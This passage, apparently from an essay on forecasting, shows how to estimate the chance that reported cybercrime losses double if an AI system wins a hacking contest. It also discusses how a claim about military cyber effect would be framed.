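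The claim about effect needs its own forecast. One version is that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2029 will be at least twice those of 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that the AI wins the contest, a 30 percent chance that losses double if it wins, and a 20 percent chance that they double if it doesn't. The overall chance of doubling is then

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26, or 26 percent.

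The difference between 30 and 20 percent is only a rough measure of what the forecaster thinks the skill would do, because a world in which an AI wins the contest probably also has better AI in other fields and more criminals using it. Karger and colleagues similarly warn that their scenarios may differ in more than AI capabilities. Defenders could use the same skill to repair their software first, so a forecaster might reasonably put the chance of doubling lower if the AI wins than if it loses.

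A claim about military effect would need a different outcome, such as a cyberattack that cuts off electricity to at least a million people for a day during a war. Even that would be only one successful attack. Forecasting a lasting advantage would mean predicting that the same country could repeat the attack a year later, after its enemy had had time to fix the flaws it used and copy the AI system.
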